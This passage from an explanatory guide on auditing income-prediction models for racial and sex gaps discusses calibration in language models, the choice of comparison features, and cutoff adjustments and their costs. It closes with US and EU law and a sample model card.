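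The calibration check by race gave the clearest evidence of a model's fault. Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than those of Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. If the difference is the same near the cutoff, a Black person needs a real chance 17 percentage points higher than an Asian person's to get the same prediction from Mixtral. Unequal incomes cannot cause this difference, because the people compared have the same real chance of a high income.

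Cruz and colleagues did not find such striking differences in the other models, and some versions without instruction training overestimated Black people's incomes instead. An analyst therefore has to test each model separately. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

*TabXLLM* (2025) tested somewhat newer models on UCI Adult without examples. DeepSeek-R1 was right 79% of the time and the two larger Qwen3 models about 76%. Predicting that no one is a high earner is right for about 76% of the full dataset, so if the test had the usual share of high earners, these models did little better. The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of only about 200 people and a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the newer models are calibrated for each group.

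Wording can also affect a language model's prediction. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) reports an example in which the prediction for one UCI Adult record changed with the style of the question while the facts stayed the same. After a Llama model rewrote the question in the style of a white man, another language model, OpenThinker, correctly predicted an income above $50,000. One record cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests repeating the audit with several wordings of each question, a test that boosted trees do not need.

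### Should the comparison hold occupation fixed?

American women earned about 85% as much as men in 2024. In analyses that hold hours, occupation, education and experience fixed, the figure is about 95%. Many people consider the second figure the fair one because it compares similar workers. Critics reply that it leaves out much of the inequality, since women may have been steered away from better-paid occupations or may work fewer hours because they do more of the childcare.

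The original three-tier example shows how much the result depends on which characteristics are held fixed. Suppose that everyone in groups A and B has the same schooling, and that employers promote A's workers more readily. The entire 21-point gap in base rates is unexplained if an analyst holds only schooling fixed, but none of it is if the analyst holds the job tier fixed. Both calculations are correct, but the second counts the inequality caused by unequal promotion as explained.

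A good reply to the critics is that the comparison tests the model. To find out whether its scores are wrong for B, one has to hold fixed every feature the model uses, including occupation and hours. If a gap remains between people with the same features, the scores need attention; otherwise, the features account for the gap. The comparison does not show whether people reached their jobs fairly. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that showing a model is calibrated does not answer an objection to the best possible predictor itself. Pfohl and colleagues limit their method to cases where predicting as well as possible for every group serves the goal of fairness, and they warn against assuming that it does.

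The reply is sound for diagnosis but less helpful for the decision that follows. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe how Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike wanted to judge how an institution used the scores. Their disagreement also applies to the three-tier model. A lender who asks whether applicants can repay a loan has some reason to hold occupation fixed, since a person's current job affects their current income. An employer who uses the model to decide whom to promote has much less reason to, because its own past promotions helped determine who holds the top-tier jobs.

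## Decide what to change and what to report

Each cause of a gap needs its own remedy, and the wrong remedy can shrink the gap without helping anyone. The table pairs each finding with the change that addresses it.

| Finding | Evidence for it | What to change | What will not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable measurement | The interval includes both zero and a gap that matters, or retraining changes the verdict | Test more people from the smaller group and average over retrained models | A different model |
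| Poor label | The gap moves with the threshold, or when the analyst drops filled-in incomes | Set the threshold to suit the decision, rebuild the label from wages, or predict a more relevant outcome | More records with the same label |
| Too few records | The smaller group's error is still falling at the end of its learning curve | Collect more records from that group, in the place where the model will be used | Copies of existing records |
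| Weak features | A new or finer feature lowers one group's errors much more than the other's | Add or refine features, and give missing values their own category | More records, or another method for equalising groups |
| Wrong model type | A more flexible model lowers the group's errors on the same data | Use the flexible model, or train a separate one for the group | More records of the same kind |
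| Unequal incomes | Scores are accurate for each group, similar people get similar results, and the other checks find little | Decide whether to move the cutoff, change the use of the model or leave it alone | Further training |

A real gap often has several causes, so the analyst should make one change at a time and measure the gap again on the same test people. The label should be changed first, because a new label can change the result of every other check.

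Sometimes a narrower label is better. US police arrest white and Black people at different rates for the same minor offences, such as drug use, so a model trained on all arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how developers instead predict arrests for violent offences, where they expect less distortion.

Adjusting the cutoff separately for each group should come last. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) developed a widely used method for this, but they recommend it only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

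### When unequal incomes are what remains

The three-tier model from the earlier sections has no fault to repair, yet it identifies 68% of group A's high earners and 31% of group B's. A lender could close this gap by treating the groups differently. The cheapest way is to approve 81% of B's middle-tier workers, chosen at random, and refuse everyone in A's middle tier.

| | One cutoff | Adjusted for B |
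|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 68% / 31% | 68% / 68% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 15% / 3% | 15% / 22% |
| Precision, A / B | 80% / 80% | 80% / 52% |
| Accuracy, both groups together | 78.5% | 76.1% |

The lender approves 243 more people from B. About 97 of them are high earners it would otherwise have rejected, and the other 146 are lower earners who may struggle to repay.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would say this corrects the wrong thing. A 50% cutoff implies that a wrong approval does as much harm as a wrong refusal. On that assumption, lending to people with a 40% chance of a high income does more harm than good, and much of the harm falls on group B. If a wrong refusal were twice as bad as a wrong approval, the right cutoff would be 33% for everyone. The middle tier of both groups would then get loans, and the gap would fall to 17 points without treating the groups differently.

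They illustrate the harm with Broward County court data, assuming that judges should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. To equalise false positive rates with the least harm, judges would have to detain white defendants whose risk is at least about 17%, but Black defendants only if their risk is at least about 31%. (These two figures are swapped in the paper, which contradicts its conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter rule.) Judges would then detain some low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk Black defendants, whose victims would often live in Black neighbourhoods.

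In 2023, Corbett-Davies and Goel published a later version of the paper with three co-authors, extending the argument to college admissions. A college that enforced one of several popular definitions of fairness could end up with a class that was both less diverse and less well prepared than if it had pursued diversity and preparation directly. They advise choosing the outcomes first and then designing the rule. The rule can include group-specific standards, for instance if a bank wanted to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

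The weak point in this argument, at least for lending, is that the bank chooses the cutoff to suit its own profits, and that cutoff may not be the best one for applicants.

To protect people whom a model wrongly refuses, Hardt, Price and Srebro propose "equal opportunity", which requires equal true positive rates across groups. In lending, this means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. When a score predicts poorly for a group, the harm normally falls on its creditworthy members. Equal opportunity shifts that harm to the lender, who, unlike the applicants, can buy better data. Hardt and colleagues accept that minority applicants who will default also get loans more easily.

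Corbett-Davies and Goel object that an organisation can equalise false positive rates by using its data less well. Their objection is weaker here, because a better feature would narrow the gap in true positive rates. If no such feature exists, the lender keeps bearing the cost.

Hardt and colleagues also say that failing their test does not prove unfairness, and they illustrate this with two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the best score depends partly on a person's group, or on a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups. The relationship between group, score and true outcome is identical in both scenarios, so an audit that uses only those three columns gives the same result for each.

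Ding and colleagues do not argue for any particular correction, but they reject the idea that explaining a gap is enough. Even the best classifier will be wrong about many people in census data, and the choice of data and model determines which people. Ding and colleagues want developers to confront that choice rather than wait for a better dataset to remove it. So an analyst who has traced a gap to unequal incomes still has to say why high earners in the poorer group should bear more of the mistakes.

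### Do the records show what the decision is about?

Some of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities that a decision ought to depend on from the facts that someone has recorded. A college may care about perseverance but see only a survey score for it. Nobody can observe the underlying quality, so a designer has to assume something about it, and they describe two common assumptions, which they call worldviews:

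- "What you see is what you get" means that the records reflect the underlying qualities accurately, or nearly so. The designer should then treat people with similar records similarly, which favours a single cutoff.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have essentially the same underlying qualities, so the differences in the records come from distortion. The designer should then give the groups similar results.

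*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example that fits the "we're all equal" worldview. If two groups reoffend equally often but police arrest members of one group more often, a model trained on arrests will recommend longer sentences for that group, and few people would think this is justified.

A wrong assumption about whether the records are accurate does harm either way. If the records are distorted, a single cutoff carries the distortion into the decisions. If the groups really differ in the relevant quality, requiring equal results means that some members of the stronger group lose out to less qualified members of the other.

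Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ today, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools, and the decision-maker chooses to disregard those differences. A college has more reason to do so than a lender asking whether someone can make next month's payment.

For income, the assumption can be partly tested. Apart from the errors described earlier, the survey records income fairly well, so a lender interested in current income can mostly trust the label. An employer who treats income as evidence of ability cannot trust it that way, but could give applicants a work test and compare the results with their pay instead of choosing a worldview without evidence.

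### What a correction costs on census data

Ding and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when the demographic parity gap between white and Black workers on ACSIncome is closed. They compared two methods. One adjusts the cutoff for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. The other, LFR (learning fair representations), recodes the data before training to hide each person's group while keeping as much other information as possible. They applied each method to the whole country and to each state separately.

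| | Accuracy, national | Gap, national | Accuracy, by state | Gap, by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Cutoffs adjusted by group | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |

Adjusting the cutoffs nationally caused about 25 more mistakes per 1,000 people and removed almost the whole gap. LFR caused about 30 more mistakes per 1,000 and narrowed the gap by about one point. Adjusting the cutoffs state by state was more accurate than adjusting them nationally.

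Adjusting the cutoffs lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. LFR narrowed the gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others.

When Ding and colleagues closed the gap in one state and tested the model in the other 49, the gap often reappeared. The adjusted cutoffs suit the scores of people in the first state, and other states have a different mix of jobs and pay. Time mattered less than place, as models corrected on 2014 data still had almost the same gap in 2018. An organisation that moves a corrected model to a new place should therefore measure the gap again before using it.

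Ding and colleagues conjecture that no method will beat adjusting the cutoffs of the best ordinary model on these datasets. They base this on a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which shows that if the original scores are close to those of the best possible predictor, the adjusted predictions are close to the best that meet the same fairness condition. The ceiling that Wang and colleagues estimated for UCI Adult also supports the conjecture.

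The choice of what to equalise can matter more than the choice of method. Hardt and colleagues compared lending rules on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for a lender who makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The most profitable rule set a separate cutoff for each race with no fairness condition. A single cutoff for everyone kept 99.3% of that profit, equal true positive rates kept 92.8%, equal true and false positive rates kept 80.2%, and approving the same share of each race kept 69.8%.

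An organisation can also close only part of a gap. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* tests this on the predicted log incomes of Californians. Before correction, the predictions for white and non-white people at the same rank within their group differed by about 20% on average. Removing more than 90% of this gap lowered R², the share of the variation in log income that the model explains, from 0.582 to 0.574. Halving the gap lowered R² by only about 0.003, so removing the first half reduced accuracy less than removing most of the rest.

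The drop in R² is small partly because the "non-white" group combines Asian people with others who earn much less on average. When the researchers separated white, Black and Asian people, the widest gap at every setting was between Black and Asian people, although white people made up about three quarters of the sample. An audit that compared each group only with white people would have missed it. Narrowing the gaps as much as the method allowed reduced the widest one by 71% and lowered R² by about 0.01. These results come from a single split of the data, and the method requires each person's race to make a prediction.

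Another approach is to build the correction into a pretrained tabular model, such as the TabPFN models described earlier. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained a network on artificial tables. In each table, the training program picked one column to represent sex or race. One part of the network learned to predict the label, and another learned to guess the chosen column. Training also adjusted the part they shared to make that guess harder. A bank could then mark the sex column in its own data and get predictions with a smaller gap without retraining the model.

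Kenfack and colleagues tested the network on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, combining five prediction problems, three characteristics (sex, age and race) and eight states. Its gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of TabPFN 2.5, the strongest ordinary pretrained model in the test, and its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower, depending on how strongly training discouraged the guess. These are averages over all tasks, so the loss of accuracy for income and race alone could be quite different.

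The network shrinks gaps by discarding information about sex, race and age. On income data from Alabama, a separate model could guess these traits from the internal features of a comparable ordinary network with an average AUC of 0.75. With the strongest setting of the new method, this fell to 0.54, close to chance. Occupation and hours also carry information about sex, so the network may lose some of what makes them useful for predicting pay. A bank should compare true positive rates and calibration for each group before and after adopting the method.

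### One predictor, two purposes

CDEI, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, uses UCI Adult in a worked example about a company advertising a premium credit card to high earners. Suppose a public agency instead used the predictions to find people who are owed help, and everyone below the income threshold qualified. Real programmes use much lower limits. The three-tier model would make the same predictions in both cases, but its errors would harm different people.

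| | Advertising a card | Finding people owed help |
|---|---|---|
| People the model should find | Those above the threshold | Those below the threshold |
| Missed in group A | 150 of 470 (32%) | 80 of 530 (15%) |
| Missed in group B | 180 of 260 (69%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |

The model serves group B much worse when used for the card, but it serves group A worse when used for the agency, because more of A's low earners hold top-tier jobs and look like high earners in the data. An auditor who equalised the true positive rate for the agency because it is the usual measure would be correcting the wrong errors.

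The stakes also differ. A high earner who never sees the advertisement loses little, and so does a lower earner who sees it, if the company checks income before issuing the card. Lowering the cutoff for group B, or for everyone, would mostly cost the company some money in wasted advertising. But someone who misses out on help may go without food or medicine.

CDEI also considers letting the company target men and women at different rates if the difference comes from weekly hours, which it treats as a legitimate factor. It then questions this choice, because the difference in hours may itself be unfair. This concern matters less for the advertisement than it would for a promotion or a pension.

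The agency may not need the prediction at all. If a letter costs $1 and reaching someone who qualifies is worth $100, it is worth writing to anyone with more than a 1% chance of qualifying. Even in the top tier the chance is 20%, so the agency should write to everyone, and the gap disappears. The 2023 paper by Corbett-Davies and Goel and their co-authors makes a similar point about diabetes screening. When there are enough tests for everyone, a doctor can weigh the benefit and inconvenience for each patient separately.

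But if the agency can make only 900 home visits, it will find the most people who qualify by visiting the 900 workers in the bottom tier. It would then reach 51% of A's low earners and 73% of B's. Narrowing this gap would mean replacing some of these visits with ones less likely to find someone who qualifies. The 2023 paper uses college admissions as its example of such a tradeoff, where people can reasonably disagree about how to balance the goals.

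### The law in December 2026

US employment law lets workers challenge a practice that disadvantages a group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. This principle is called disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma with little relation to the job. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the principle from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Workers can still sue employers because neither step repeals the Civil Rights Act. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to drop disparate impact from the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so lenders should check that rule's current wording. Correcting a gap also carries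 legal risk, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Developers often rely on the "four-fifths rule", which compares the rates at which groups are selected, but *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* notes that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring, hiring and deciding who gets public benefits, to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to examine it for bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

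### A sample report

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model, covering its intended uses, its data and its results for each group. They also recommended reporting results for combinations of groups, and cited a failed lawsuit against General Motors to explain why. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in its factories, so Black women got neither kind of job.

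The sample below uses their idea to report the 14.8-point gap between white and Black workers that Ding and colleagues found. Its checks use published results, with a note wherever a result concerns another model or only California.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Gradient-boosted trees; 1,599,229 workers in the 2018 American Community Survey; state of residence is not a feature |
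| Label | Total personal income above $50,000, including pensions and investments |
| Intended use | Comparing prediction methods; unsuitable for lending, hiring or measuring inequality in the United States |
| Gap | The model finds 66.5% of white high earners and 51.7% of Black high earners, a gap of 14.8 points |
| Who bears the errors | High-earning Black workers, if a lender relied on the predictions |
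| Uncertainty | About 3 points either way if the test included 1,000 high-earning Black workers, less if it included more; chance is an unlikely explanation |
| Check: label | On 1994 data, the gap between men and women changed with the threshold; nobody has yet repeated this for race on the 2018 data at about $85,000, the 1994 threshold in 2018 prices |
| Check: number of records | The gap was 11.5 points with 49,531 records from 1994, so more data did not obviously help, but the survey, features and real threshold also changed |
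| Check: features | Separate models for each state raised accuracy by 1.1 points and narrowed the demographic parity gap by 0.8 points, so location explains a little |
| Check: model type | Four types of model had demographic parity gaps of 32 to 36 points between the most and least favoured racial and ethnic groups (California only) |
| Check: similar people | Scores were close to calibrated for most groups, and adding race improved predictions only slightly (another model, California only) |
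| Cause found | Unequal incomes, and the differences in jobs, schooling and hours that go with them, probably account for much of the gap; most of the evidence is indirect |
| Causes not excluded | Incomes that the Census Bureau filled in from other people; job codes that describe Black workers' pay less precisely; people the survey misses; too few records in some occupations |
| Groups not examined | Black women and Black men separately |
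| Decision | Leave the cutoff alone while the model serves only for research; before any other use, name the people whom each kind of mistake would harm and measure the gap again in the place of use |
| Next check | Add up the model's scores in each group to see how large a gap they imply, then compare it with 14.8 points |
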